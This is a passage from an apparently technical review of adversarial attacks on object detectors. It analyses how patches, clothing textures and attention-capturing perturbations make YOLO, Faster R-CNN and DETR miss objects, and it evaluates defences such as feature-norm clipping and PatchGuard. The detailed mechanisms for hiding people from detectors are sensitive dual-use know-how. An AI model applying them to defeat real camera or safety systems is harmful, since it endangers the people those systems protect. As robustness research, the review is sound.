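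These cases suggest that the type of error depends on which stage of the detector the attack disrupts. Scattering the fine features seems to cause detections of objects that aren't there, distorting the offsets seems to displace boxes, and losing fine detail seems to cause a wrong label while the coarse evidence for an object remains. This is roughly what the detector's design would lead one to expect, and it is a good hypothesis to test, but each interpretation is based on a single hand-picked image.

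The individual comparisons also have problems. The train example compares backbone features at the finest scale with box offsets at the coarsest, so scale and stage change together. Trains are large, and the pyramid handles large objects at its coarse levels, so P2 might look unchanged under almost any attack that moved a train's box. In the bear example, the region head chooses the label, and in the usual design it takes the features of large objects from the coarser maps, so the difference at P2 may not have contributed to the mistake.

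The description of the bear also shows how flexible such readings are. Vellaichamy and colleagues first say that both saliency maps emphasize the lower half of the face, and that the eyes lose emphasis under attack. Later in the same paragraph, they say the attacked map shows less emphasis on the lower half. A quantitative measure would have been harder to interpret in two ways. For instance, they could have measured the change in activation inside the bear's box at every level, compared it with the change due to random noise, and repeated this for a few hundred images.

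### Feature displacement in 1,050 photographs

In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed a clothing texture that hides pedestrians from cameras mounted high above the ground. They collected a much larger sample, with 525 real photographs that include the texture and 525 that don't. They extracted YOLOv5's features just before its prediction layers, compressed them, and plotted each photograph as a point in the plane using t-SNE.

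The clean and attacked points occupy regions that are displaced but partly overlap. Huang and colleagues enlarged six parts of the plot. In four, clean and attacked points from the same kind of scene separate clearly, and in the other two they nearly coincide. The attack lowered the detector's mean confidence that a person is present from 84.3% to 39.4%, and 392 of the 525 attacked photographs scored below the detection threshold of 0.5. Huang and colleagues conclude that the texture suppresses the features specific to people and shifts them in a consistent direction.

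How well the plot supports this depends on how t-SNE works. For each photograph i, t-SNE gives every other photograph j a neighbour weight proportional to exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²), where d_ij is the distance between their features. It chooses each σ_i so that all photographs have about the same effective number of neighbours. Then it moves the points in the plane until the neighbour weights there match the original ones as closely as possible.

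So t-SNE can show which photographs are similar. If attacked points sit mainly beside other attacked points, the attack has probably changed the features enough to alter which photographs resemble each other. The plot can't show how far the features moved, because adjusting σ_i removes much of the information about absolute distance. It also can't show whether they moved in a consistent direction, because directions in the plot don't correspond to fixed directions in feature space. Huang and colleagues could have tested for a consistent direction by subtracting the clean features from the attacked ones for matched scenes and checking whether the differences pointed the same way.

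The bigger problem is that the two sets of photographs differ in clothing as well as in whether the attack succeeded. Any loud, unusual garment would probably move the features, even one that caused the detector no trouble. A third set, with a harmless texture in similar colours, would separate the effect of the attack from that of the clothing. It would also help to check whether the detector's confidence fell most on the photographs whose features moved most, starting with the two regions where clean and attacked points nearly coincide.

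The evidence for suppression is a little more direct, but incomplete. On YOLOv2, the average size of the feature activations was 12% lower with the AdvSerial texture (3.207) than with AdvReal, a rival attack (3.627). Huang and colleagues give no value for ordinary clothing, so the comparison can't show that either texture lowered the activations. The measure also covers all features, including any unrelated to people.

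Huang and colleagues also drew Grad-CAM maps for six examples. On clean images, the bright areas follow the head, torso and limbs. With AdvReal they gather on the patch, and with AdvSerial they spread out and lose the shape of the body. The two attacks quite plausibly work differently, with AdvReal drawing the detector's response to the patch and AdvSerial weakening its response to the person. But any person whose score has collapsed might also produce a diffuse map, since there is little left to attribute. If the software rescales each map to full brightness, weak and scattered traces will look as strong as the outline of a pedestrian in a clean image. Huang and colleagues call these maps attention heatmaps, but they are saliency maps that the researcher computes afterwards, unlike the attention weights that a transformer itself uses.

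### Whether saliency maps are faithful

All these readings assume that a saliency map is faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful map as one that marks every region with a substantial effect on the output and nothing else. A map can look sensible without being faithful. For example, a method that only traced the outlines of objects would produce convincing maps for any detector, even one that had learned nothing.

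One test of a saliency map is to scramble the network's learned weights and draw the map again. If the map barely changes, it can't have depended much on what the network learned. A second test retrains the network on random labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes earlier work on image classifiers in which Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper variant of Grad-CAM, failed both tests. Plain Grad-CAM did better, and Vellaichamy and colleagues chose it partly because it had passed. But the results depend on the version of the test, since some methods that failed the original passed a later reformulation. *Sanity Checks* extended the randomization tests to detectors, and the explanations from one small model, EfficientDet-D0, passed. Passing shows only that a map depends on the model, and the map could still mark the wrong regions.

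Other researchers test whether the marked pixels affect the model's score. A deletion test removes pixels in order of saliency, and the score should fall quickly if the map is faithful. An insertion test adds the same pixels to an empty image, and the score should rise quickly. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) adapted both tests to detectors. It deleted or inserted 1% of the area at a time, up to the total area of the detected boxes, and filled deleted areas with random colours.

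The two tests often disagree. *EvalAttAI* (2023) reports that maps that did well on deletion did badly on insertion, and vice versa. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that the results also depend on how much the researcher removes at each step, what replaces it, and whether the score is for the predicted or the true class. It also describes a stricter experiment in which researchers removed the most salient features and retrained the model from scratch. Several attribution methods ranked features hardly better than chance. But later work found that filling removed areas with a fixed value can distort this kind of test.

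That review found that changes too small to see can alter a saliency map, which is its most worrying result for anyone studying attacks. An attacked image contains such a change, so if its map differs from the clean one, the detector may be using different evidence, or the attribution method may be fragile. One way to tell is to add an equally small perturbation that doesn't change the detections. If the map changes just as much, its change under attack has little to do with the detector's failure.

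Deletion tests are also harder to interpret on attacked images, because deleting pixels can remove the attack. Suppose a patch keeps the detector from finding a dog, and a saliency map correctly marks the patch as responsible. Covering the patch raises the dog's score again, so the correct map would fail the usual test, in which deleting important pixels should lower the score.

### Relevance maps as a shared weakness

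If different detectors rely on the same parts of an image, an attack that disrupts this reliance in one of them should disrupt it in the others. Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, built an attack on that idea. Their relevance map is a kind of saliency map. It starts with an amount of relevance at the output and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it at each step among the activations that contributed, until it reaches the pixels. To cover several boxes at once, they start with

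R_n = y_n(1 − y_n) for each output n that they want to explain, and

R_n = −y_n × (the average of the y values of those outputs) for every other output,

where y_n is the predicted probability. The negative values help to remove regions that support competing outputs. The perturbation then suppresses this map instead of the predictions themselves.

Chen and colleagues computed the perturbation on YOLOv3, with a bound of 16/255, and tested it on eight other detectors. Faster R-CNN fell from 40.7 mAP to 17.0, and most of the others lost about half their score. EfficientDet, the most accurate, fell less, from 53.9 to 35.0. As evidence that detectors share relevance maps, Chen and colleagues point to examples such as a stop sign for which three detectors have similar maps.

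The attack clearly transfers, but that doesn't establish why. Random noise alone lowered Faster R-CNN's score to 31.6, and DAG, an earlier attack on the detector's predictions, lowered it to 23.4. The basic relevance attack lowered it to 20.5, and reached 17.0 only when combined with a separate technique that averages over copies of the image at different brightness. On these figures, attacking relevance instead of predictions accounts for about three points of the drop.

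Shared features could explain much of the transfer without reference to relevance maps. All nine detectors are convolutional. Attacking class scores transferred better than attacking box sizes, which left Faster R-CNN at 32.5, and Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because the backbones were pretrained on classification. They also cite earlier attacks that changed a network's relevance map but not its prediction, and others that changed the prediction but not the map. So a disrupted map is neither necessary nor sufficient for an error, at least in the networks those attacks were designed for.

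Detection transformers are a harder test of the shared-map idea. Yahn and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the relevance attack reduced DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone to a score of 27.2 and a detector built on Swin, a transformer backbone, to 47.2. DETR's usual clean score is 42.1, so it lost about 35%, compared with 58% for Faster R-CNN. Swin's loss is less certain because clean scores vary between versions, but a detector that scores 47.2 is still very usable. In the same comparison, DAG left DETR at 28.6 and Swin at 50.7, so attacking relevance lowered the scores by only 1.4 and 3.5 points more than attacking predictions did.

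The effect therefore carries over weakly to transformers, but it is also weak on EfficientDet, a convolutional detector that lost only 35%, the same share as DETR. DETR may have lost more than Swin because its backbone is convolutional. In the same comparison, an attack on backbone features brought DETR down to 12.7 but left Swin at 42.3, although it used five times as many optimization steps. Shared backbone features could explain this pattern at least as well as shared relevance.

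Other work also finds a gap between convolutional and transformer-based detectors. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (2023) found a large difference between the perturbations made on the two families. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) reports that attacks computed on DETR models work on other DETR models but have limited effect on Faster R-CNN, which is convolutional. This gap would be hard to explain if all detectors had the same relevance maps and disrupting those maps caused the failures.

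### Pixels that are sufficient for a detection

Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, tested the influence of pixels by intervening on them. For each detection, they looked for a minimal sufficient pixel set, which is a set of pixels that still produces the detection when a neutral value replaces the rest of the image, but no longer does if any pixel is removed from the set. Their method, BlackCAtt, treats the detector as a black box. It finds these sets by covering parts of the image and ranking pixels by their effect on the output, then attacks only the pixels in the set.

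In 62% of cases, the set of pixels sufficient for detecting an object was not fully inside the detection's box, although one would expect those pixels to lie on the object. In one example, a box around a cake fills most of the picture, and blurring a few pixels outside it makes the detection vanish. The detection's confidence was only 0.27 to begin with, so it was not hard to remove. Across many images, a single simple change to the part of the set inside the box removed the detection 7.8% of the time on YOLO, compared with 3.3% for the part outside. The successful changes outside the box were smaller, covering about 950 pixels on average instead of 3,000. On RT-DETR, a faster relative of DETR, both rates were about 0.1% or less.

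Knowing the set also lets existing attacks alter fewer pixels. When Navaratnarajah and colleagues restricted a black-box attack to these pixels, the average share of the image it altered fell from 98.7% to 7.2%, while its success rate at removing detections on YOLO fell only from 27.7% to 24.0%. This is good evidence that the sets contain pixels that matter. It is stronger evidence than a saliency map alone because the researchers changed the pixels and observed the result.

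They argue that this makes the attacks fully explainable, because if a set of pixels causes the detection, changing the set can remove it. This is a reasonable but incomplete explanation at the level of the input. Many images may contain several sufficient sets, and changing one leaves others that can still cause the detection. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest this as a reason their attacks sometimes fail. Changing pixels outside the chosen set can also help an attacker. Another attack, limited to 0.5% of the image, removed 76.9% of detections when it could choose any pixels and 64.1% when it had to stay within the set.

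The sufficient set also explains only why the detector originally found the cat, not why it later lost it. Adding noise to those pixels may destroy the evidence for a cat or may create evidence for something else, and the set is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which happened. Masking everything outside the set is also a problem, because the detector then processes an image unlike anything in its training data.

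Most importantly, the same pixel set is consistent with many internal failures. Suppose that blurring a strip of carpet beside the cat makes the box disappear. The backbone's features over the cat have receptive fields that include the carpet, so the blur may have weakened those features. It may instead have left them intact and disrupted a later stage. BlackCAtt would return the same pixels in both cases, because it uses only the image and the final boxes. Its pixel sets still identify where a relevant change enters the network, so a researcher with access to the activations can trace that change forward.

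## How a small patch gains influence in a convolutional detector

When the attack is an adversarial patch, researchers know which pixels changed and can trace their effect through the network. A patch may cover only a few percent of the image and still make the detector miss an object that the patch doesn't touch. Convolution and pooling explain most of this effect. In many networks, they also produce a group of unusually large feature vectors at the patch's position, which makes the patch recognizable.

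### How far a patch reaches

Each three-by-three filter layer widens the receptive field by two pixels. After the network halves its resolution, each such layer adds four pixels, and after a second halving each adds eight. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) reports a receptive field 483 pixels across for ResNet-50, a common backbone. This is more than twice the width of the 224-pixel images the network often receives, so almost any patch is inside the receptive field of almost every position in the last feature map.

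But the pixels in a receptive field have unequal influence, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed by counting paths. Take a single row of pixels and two layers of filters, each three pixels wide with all weights equal to 1. The output depends on five pixels. The middle one can reach it by three paths, its neighbours by two each, and the outermost pixels by one each. A third layer makes the counts 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. With more layers the pattern approaches a Gaussian curve, and for n layers of filters of width k its standard deviation is

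σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12).

For 20 layers of three-pixel filters, the receptive field is 41 pixels wide but σ is only 3.7, so about 95% of the influence comes from the central 15 pixels. Luo and colleagues call this central region the effective receptive field. With 80 layers, the receptive field is about four times as wide, at 161 pixels, but σ is 7.3, so the effective receptive field is only twice as wide.

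The proof covers simplified networks without the nonlinear steps of real ones, but simulations with those steps gave nearly the same shape. Training and lowering the resolution both enlarge the effective field, while skip connections, which let activations bypass layers, shrink it. A patch should therefore affect nearby positions strongly and distant ones weakly.

Pooling can turn a strong local effect into a misclassification of the whole image. Many image classifiers average the feature vectors at all positions and compute the class scores from the average, so a few very large vectors can outweigh the rest. Xiang and colleagues saw this in ResNet-50 on a set of ten image classes. A patch covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of positions that pointed to a wrong class from 15.3% to 56.4%. The network misclassified 99.1% of the images, even though over 40% of positions still pointed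 to the right class.

Detectors make predictions from local features instead of averaging over the whole image. YOLO makes a separate prediction at each grid position, and Faster R-CNN's region head pools features only within each proposal. A patch on someone's shirt can therefore dominate the pooled features for that person, while a patch in the corner of the image can affect those features only through their receptive fields.

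### Large feature vectors at the patch

A universal adversarial patch has to produce the same wrong label on any image and at any location. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) argues that such a patch can fool a classifier only by producing feature vectors with very large norms (lengths) at its own position.

Let f_ij be the clean feature vector at position (i, j) of an h-by-w map, and d_ij the change that the patch makes to it. If w_y holds the classifier's weights for class y, the score of that class is, apart from a small constant,

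S_y = (1/hw) Σ (f_ij + d_ij) · w_y.

The attack succeeds if the target class scores higher than the true class. Yu and colleagues assume that the weights of the two classes are perpendicular, that the clean features point exactly towards the true class, and that the patch pushes in the best possible direction, towards the target and away from the true class. The condition for success then becomes

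√2 Σ‖d_ij‖ > Σ‖f_ij‖.

On a seven-by-seven map where every clean vector has norm 1, the changes must add up to more than 49/√2, or about 35. Spread over the whole map, that is 0.71 per position. Squeezed into nine positions, it is 3.9 each. The effective receptive field does the squeezing, because the patch has little influence on positions far from it. If g_ij is the patch's estimated influence on position (i, j), the ratio R of the largest change to the average clean norm satisfies

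R = max‖d_ij‖ / mean‖f_ij‖ > (hw/√2) × (max g_ij / Σ g_ij).

For ResNet-50 and a patch covering 5% of the image, this gives a minimum of 2.2, and the measured ratio was higher in 99.2% of the test images. The ratio also grew with depth, from 1.05 at an early stage of the network to 1.80, 2.98 and finally 3.39.

The figure of 2.2 is an estimate, not a strict minimum, because real clean features don't all point towards the true class. This makes the attack easier than the derivation assumes. The estimate still fits the measurements very well.

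Yu and colleagues then inserted layers that limit the norms. If m is the average norm over the map, a clipping layer replaces each vector f_ij with

f_ij × min(1, αm/‖f_ij‖),

which shortens any vector longer than αm and leaves its direction alone. Suppose 45 of the 49 vectors have norm 1 and the four at the patch have norm 8. The average is 1.57, so with α = 1 the layer cuts those four to 1.57. Their share of the total falls from 42% to 12%.

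Without clipping, patches reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 76.1% to 0.3%. With clipping at α = 1.1, accuracy was 73.3% on clean images and about 59.6% on attacked ones, even though Yu and colleagues optimized the patches against the clipped network. Clipping also raised two other classifiers' accuracy on attacked images to between 49% and 60%. These results are much better evidence than the measured norms alone, because the patches lost most of their effect when they couldn't produce large vectors.

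The account also predicts that clipping should work less well against patches that spread their effect. Clipping was slightly less effective against a wider patch, with accuracy of 58.3% for a square patch and 55.4% for one four times as wide as it was high. Accuracy fell to 50.6% for patches made for a single image but still meant to work anywhere in it. The derivation doesn't cover these patches, because it assumes that a patch changes the features of any image in nearly the same way. Yu and colleagues don't explain why clipping still helps so much against them.

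### Clipping in detectors

All of those tests were on classifiers, and the argument depends on averaging over the whole image. Hiding a person from a detector is easier, since the patch only needs to lower the scores at the positions where the detector would report the person. If the clean vector at such a position is f, a change of −f erases it. The ratio is then about 1, and the resulting vector has norm 0, so clipping has no effect on it.

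Even so, clipping gives detectors some protection. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) attacked Faster R-CNN with patches that hide people. Each patch's sides were a fifth as long as the diagonal of the person's box. Average precision for people was 37.3 without clipping and at least 53 with it, even against patches optimized to overcome clipping. Hiding patches of this size therefore seem to depend at least partly on large vectors.

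The protection disappeared when the patches were 1.5 times as wide and high. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of adjustable pixels the same at every size, so having more pixels to optimize does not explain the larger patches' success. The result fits the reasoning of Yu and colleagues, because a patch that covers more positions can change each of them less and still fool the detector. But a larger patch also covers more of the person, and the experiment measured precision rather than norms, so other explanations remain possible.

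Clothing with an adversarial texture covers most of the body instead of a small patch. When Zhang and colleagues optimized the texture against the clipped detector, precision fell to 0.91 on Faster R-CNN and 0.15 on FCOS, a single-stage detector. Random textures on the same clothes left it at 89 and 74, so covering the body doesn't by itself explain the failure.

Kim, Yu and Ro (2022), in *Defending Physical Adversarial Attack on Object Detection via Adversarial Patch-Feature Energy*, designed a related defence for detectors. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) says it has two parts, masking and refinement, and reports that it resisted patches in both digital and physical tests. According to Zhang and colleagues, the defence locates the patch by searching for outlying features at several depths, then clips outliers in the first layer only within that region.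 Limiting the clipping to a suspected region should do less harm to clean features elsewhere, but the defence then depends on finding the region.

The defence did almost nothing against the adversarial clothes. Precision on Faster R-CNN was 0.05 with the defence and 0.03 without it. When people wore the printed clothes, the attack succeeded in 92% of images with the defence and 96% without. Zhang and colleagues had optimized this texture against the undefended detector, without trying to evade patch-feature energy. Either the clothes don't produce the outliers that the defence looks for, or clipping the first layer doesn't prevent most of the damage.

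Attacks that weaken an object's features are the hardest for the large-norm account to explain. Huang and colleagues distinguish patches that hijack the feature map from textures, such as their own AdvSerial, that suppress a person's features across the whole body. If AdvSerial does work by suppression, there may be no large vectors to clip. One could test this directly by measuring the norms over a person in ordinary clothes and in the AdvSerial texture, and checking whether clipping restores the detection.

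Natural-looking patches may be another exception. *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) introduced a method that searches an image generator's output for a realistic picture that lowers the detector's score for a person. *IAP* (2025) produced nearly invisible patches that attack classifiers. In about 70% of its attacked images, the brightest region of the Grad-CAM map did not overlap the patch. This counts against the common view that a patch works by being the most salient thing in the picture. It is weaker evidence about norms, since a Grad-CAM map also depends on how each channel affects the score, and a patch could have large vectors without being the brightest region. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty of defending detectors against natural-looking patches to the patches' data distribution rather than to the fine, high-contrast detail that many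 people blame.

### Hiding objects the patch does not touch

*On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) presents a patch that suppresses nearly all of YOLOv3's detections, including those of objects relatively far from the patch.

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues studied the effect more systematically on YOLOv2 in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019). They put a 100×100-pixel patch in the top-left corner of 416×416-pixel images, covering less than 6% of the area, and used only images in which no object of the target class overlapped the patch. They optimized the patch to lower the class score at the positions of the target-class objects, but did not optimize it to change objectness. When scoring the results, they ignored false detections at the patch, which can lower mAP on their own.

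The patches lowered mAP from 76.0 to 55.4, while a white square or random noise in the same corner left it at about 76. Average precision fell by 34 points for aeroplanes but only 5 for dining tables. The patches didn't have to be tailored to each image. One patch per class, optimized on half of the images, lowered mAP on the other half from 76.9 to 56.2. On street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset, such patches lowered average precision from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people.

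Saha and colleagues conclude that the detector relies on context and that the patch exploits this. A detector might, for instance, treat sky as evidence for an aeroplane. But YOLOv2's receptive fields span the whole image, so the patch may affect predictions at the object's position regardless of what the detector has learned about scenes.

Two of their experiments help separate these explanations. In the first, they replaced the filters in the later layers with one-by-one filters, which can't mix neighbouring positions. The attack then had no effect: mAP was 59.55 on clean images and 59.57 on attacked ones. This confirms that the patch works through the receptive fields, but both explanations predict it. In the second, they kept the architecture and changed the training images by pasting in objects from other photographs, which made the surroundings less informative. The attack then lowered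 mAP by 5 points instead of 21, although the path from the patch to the object was still there. So the attack's effect depends on what the detector has learned about context as well as on the size of its receptive fields.

That training also lowered clean mAP by 11 points. A third version did better by penalizing the detector during training when features outside a box influenced that box's score. It summed the absolute gradients of the score over all channels at each position, then rewarded the detector for keeping more of that total inside the box. Clean mAP was 76.1, almost the same as the original detector's, so the detector apparently didn't need to rely on distant features as much as it had. Patches optimized against this version still lowered mAP by 11 points, to 64.8.

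Context can also expose an attack. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) give the example of an attack that turns a stop sign into a speed limit sign. The attack leaves the zebra crossing beside it unchanged, and zebra crossings rarely appear with speed limit signs. To detect such mismatches, they added a network to Faster R-CNN that passes information between the proposed regions and the scene as a whole. For each region, they record its features and how the network combined them with information from elsewhere. For each class, a separate autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input) learns what these records normally look like. If the detector labels a region "speed limit sign" but the autoencoder for that class reconstructs its record poorly, the region is suspicious.

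The method ranked a random attacked region as more suspicious than a random clean one 87% to 99% of the time, depending on the attack and the dataset. It caught 54% of 1,000 attacked stop signs at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of clean regions. A version that used only each region's own features caught 33%, so the relations between regions helped, though they added almost nothing for attacks that hide objects. The simpler version also had some context, because each region's features have large receptive fields.

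These results are compatible with those of Saha and colleagues. Li and colleagues altered only pixels on the attacked object or background region, so the rest of the scene remained reliable evidence. A patch in the corner, however, corrupts the evidence that the check depends on. Even in Li and colleagues' experiments, an attack on one object sometimes made the check wrongly flag another, such as the rider of a mislabelled horse.

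Li and colleagues also computed their attacks against the detector alone, and an attack optimized against both the detector and the context check might pass the check too. Saha and colleagues trained a separate network to recognize images containing their patches, and it was right 98% of the time. When they optimized the patches against that network as well, it recognized only 6% of the attacked images, and the attack was almost as strong as before.

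### Limiting the patch's reach

PatchGuard, a defence that Xiang and colleagues designed for classifiers, uses networks with small receptive fields to limit how many features a patch can affect. One of these networks, BagNet-17, replaces many of ResNet-50's three-by-three filters with one-by-one filters, which shrinks the receptive field from 483 pixels to 17.

If the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field r pixels wide, and neighbouring positions s pixels apart, the patch can affect a square of positions at most

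w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

on a side, where the brackets mean rounding up. A patch covering 3% of a 224-pixel image is about 39 pixels wide. With r = 17 and s = 8, w is 7, so the patch can reach 49 positions out of nearly 700. With ResNet-50's field of 483 pixels and spacing of 32, w is 17, but the whole map is only seven positions wide.

An attacker who controls only 49 positions needs very large values there to dominate the average, and the defence is designed to find them. For each class, it finds the w × w window with the most evidence, removes it, and adds up the rest. Suppose "cat" has 10 units of evidence outside the patch's window. If the patch adds 100 units, its window has the most evidence, so the defence removes it, leaving 10. If the patch adds only 3 units and the defence removes a clean window containing 4, the total is 10 + 3 − 4 = 9. The patch doesn't raise the total above 10 in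 either case.

This reasoning also covers patches that suppress features. At worst, a patch erases all the evidence for the true class within the patch's window, and the defence may then remove the strongest remaining window as well. If the true class still wins without the evidence from both windows, for every location of the patch, no patch of that size can change the answer. Unlike the protection from clipping, this guarantee doesn't depend on how a particular attack works.

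This defence lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, BagNet-17 with the defence classified about 55% of clean images correctly, compared with 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. It could guarantee the right answer for 32% of images against patches covering 1% of the pixels, and for 20% against patches covering 3%. With only ten classes, the loss of accuracy was much smaller: it classified 95% of clean images correctly and could guarantee the right answer for 83% even against the larger patches.

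The one-by-one version of YOLOv2 was immune to patches in the corner, but its clean mAP was 17 points lower than the original's. Average precision fell by only 6 points for bottles but by 34 for sofas, from 77.0 to 43.0. Saha and colleagues point out that smaller filters reduce the network's capacity as well as its receptive fields, but the difference between bottles and sofas suggests that much of the loss comes from the receptive fields being too small for large objects.

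## How a patch captures attention in a detection transformer

With small receptive fields, a patch affects only nearby features, but every token in DETR's encoder can attend to every other token. How much a small patch in one corner affects the rest of the image therefore depends on the attention weight it receives from the other tokens, which an optimized patch can greatly increase.

### Dot-product attention

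An encoder layer multiplies each token's feature vector x_i by three learned matrices, which gives a query q_i = x_i W_Q, a key k_i = x_i W_K and a value v_i = x_i W_V. (These queries belong to image tokens and are separate from the decoder's object queries.) The attention logit measures how well token i's query matches token j's key. It is their dot product, scaled by the length d of the vectors:

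z_ij = q_i · k_j / √d.

The softmax function turns the logits into positive weights that add up to 1,

a_ij = exp(z_ij) / Σ_m exp(z_im),

and the output for token i is the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j a_ij v_j. The layer adds this output to x_i, so the token also keeps its own features. Each layer has several heads, which do the same calculation in parallel with different matrices.

An 800 × 800 pixel image gives DETR 25 × 25 = 625 tokens. If all the logits for one query are equal, each token gets a weight of 1/625, or 0.0016. Raising one key's logit by t changes its weight to e^t / (e^t + 624). A rise of 1 has little effect (the weight becomes 0.0043), but a rise of 6.4 gives that key half of the query's attention, and a rise of 11 gives it 99%. The output is then almost exactly that token's value vector, whatever the rest of the image contains. A finer grid makes this only slightly harder.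 With 2,500 tokens, the logit has to rise by 7.8 to give the key half of the attention and by 12.4 to give it 99%.

### Why one key can attract nearly every query

Capturing one query would do little damage. To hide objects across the image, the patch's key has to score highly with most queries at once. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) shows when this is possible.

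One key can attract all the queries only if they point partly in a common direction. For example, if three queries are (4, 1), (4, −1) and (5, 0), moving a key by (2, 0) raises its dot products with them by 8, 8 and 10. If the queries were instead (4, 0), (−4, 0) and (0, 4), the same move would raise the first dot product by 8, lower the second by 8 and leave the third unchanged.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested this in a simulation. They drew each token's features at random with mean μ and variance 1, and set W_Q to −wI and W_K to wI, where I is the identity matrix. When μ is above zero, the queries and keys form separate clusters, with the queries around −wμ in every dimension and the keys around wμ. The attacker could change only one token, moving each of its features by at most ε, and succeeded if that token's key received an attention weight of at least 0.99 from at least 95% of the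 queries. The ε needed shrank as w grew, as the vectors became longer, and as μ moved away from zero.

A short calculation shows why all three matter. If the attacker subtracts ε from every feature of the token, its key moves by −wε in each dimension, and its logit with query i rises by

w² ε (√d μ + η_i),

where η_i is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that differs between queries. With w = 1, d = 64, μ = 1 and ε = 1, the logits rise by 8 on average and nearly all of them rise by between 6 and 10. Doubling w quadruples the rise. If μ is 0, the average rise is also 0, and the key loses about as many queries as it gains.

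The calculation suggests that the attacker needs the queries to share a direction, whereas Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the effect of μ to the separation between the query and key clusters. Keys far from all the queries are a convenient starting point. But if W_Q and W_K had the same sign, queries and keys would overlap, and moving one key further out in the queries' shared direction would still raise its logits by just as much.

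Trained transformers seem to meet these conditions. Their attention vectors are long, and their normalization layers usually include learned shifts that move the inputs away from zero. The weights also grow during training. The logit between two tokens depends on the matrix W_Q W_Kᵀ, whose largest singular value is the most it can stretch any vector. In layer 5 of DETR's encoder, this value rose from 1.28 before training to 49.8 after, so the same change to a token can have up to 39 times the effect on a logit. In Lovisotto and colleagues' plots of attacked images, the queries and keys formed separate clusters, and the key under the patch had moved towards the queries.

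The singular values are weaker evidence than they look, because a matrix can strongly amplify a direction in which the patch can't push a token. They also don't predict well which networks or layers are vulnerable. The image classifier DeiT-B had a larger value than the similar classifier ViT-B in each of the six layers compared, yet it resisted the attacks much better. In DETR, the smallest value, 7.9, belongs to the first layer, which Lovisotto and colleagues chose to attack. They suspected that this layer is fragile because the convolutional backbone passes it very large activations. This would fit the large feature vectors that patches produce in convolutional networks, since a long token vector tends to give a long key. Limiting the length of the vectors before they enter the encoder could test this idea.

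### Why ordinary attacks miss this route

A patch can affect the other tokens in two ways. It can change the value vector that they take in from its position, or it can change how much weight they give that position. An ordinary attack adjusts the patch's pixels step by step, following the gradient of the detector's error, and the gradient contains both effects. If A is the table of attention weights and X the tokens, the output of one head is A X W_V, and a small change to it is

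(dA) X W_V + A (dX) W_V.

Lovisotto and colleagues found that the term for the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the term for the values, both in vision transformers that classify images and in the inner layers of DETR's encoder. An attack that follows the gradient therefore treats the weights as nearly constant and works mostly through the values.

The softmax explains much of this. The derivative of a weight a with respect to its own logit is a(1 − a), which is 0.0016 for a key that starts with a weight of 0.0016. Raising that key's logit by 1 adds less than 0.3 percentage points to its weight. Once the key has half of the attention, the derivative is 0.25, and raising the logit by 1 adds over 20 points. Raising the logit far enough would make the attack work, but the first increases change the weight so little that the gradient barely pushes the optimization in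 that direction.

Lovisotto and colleagues avoided the problem by adding a term to the attacker's objective that rewards high logits for the patch's key. The logits come before the softmax, so their gradient doesn't fade when the weight is close to 0 or 1. A rival method, Patch-Fool, rewards high attention weights after the softmax, so it should suffer from the small gradients. In a comparison on ViT-B with the same optimizer, Patch-Fool left 17.5% of images correctly classified, while the attacks on logits left 0.1%. Jayasundara and colleagues later found the same difference on DETR with bounded perturbations that disrupt attention. Their attack reduced mAP to 0.97 when it optimized the logits, but only to 7.96 when it optimized the weights.

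The gradient imbalance explains the results on DETR less well than the results on classifiers. In the first encoder layer, where the DETR attack acts, the gradient term for the attention weights was only about five times smaller than the other term, compared with 14 to 29 times smaller in the next four layers. The ordinary attack should therefore have been able to exploit attention more easily there than elsewhere, but it still did much less damage than was possible.

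### Patches against DETR

For the DETR experiments, Lovisotto and colleagues used 100 COCO photographs and put a 64-by-64-pixel patch near the top-left corner, covering less than 0.64% of the image. They optimized each patch to make the detector miss objects. When scoring, they ignored boxes that lay mostly on the patch, so the scores reflect the patch's effect on the rest of the image. They tested two backbones, ResNet-50 (R50) and the deeper ResNet-101 (R101). The DC5 versions double the resolution of the last feature map, which gives them four times as many tokens.

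| Detector | Clean mAP | Ordinary patch | Patch that also targets attention | Patch that targets only attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 | 29.52 |
| DC5-R50 | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 | 15.03 |
| R101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 | 2.05 |
| DC5-R101 | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 | 10.18 |

Adding the attention term made the patch more damaging on all four detectors and at both smaller sizes tested. The last column, which is the most informative about the mechanism, shows patches that Lovisotto and colleagues optimized only to attract queries in the first encoder layer, without using the detector's output. On R101, this was enough to remove nearly every detection. Across all detectors and patch sizes, these patches beat the ordinary ones in nine of twelve comparisons. The exceptions were smaller patches on the two R50 models, which suggests that a patch needs to be a certain size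 to capture attention reliably.

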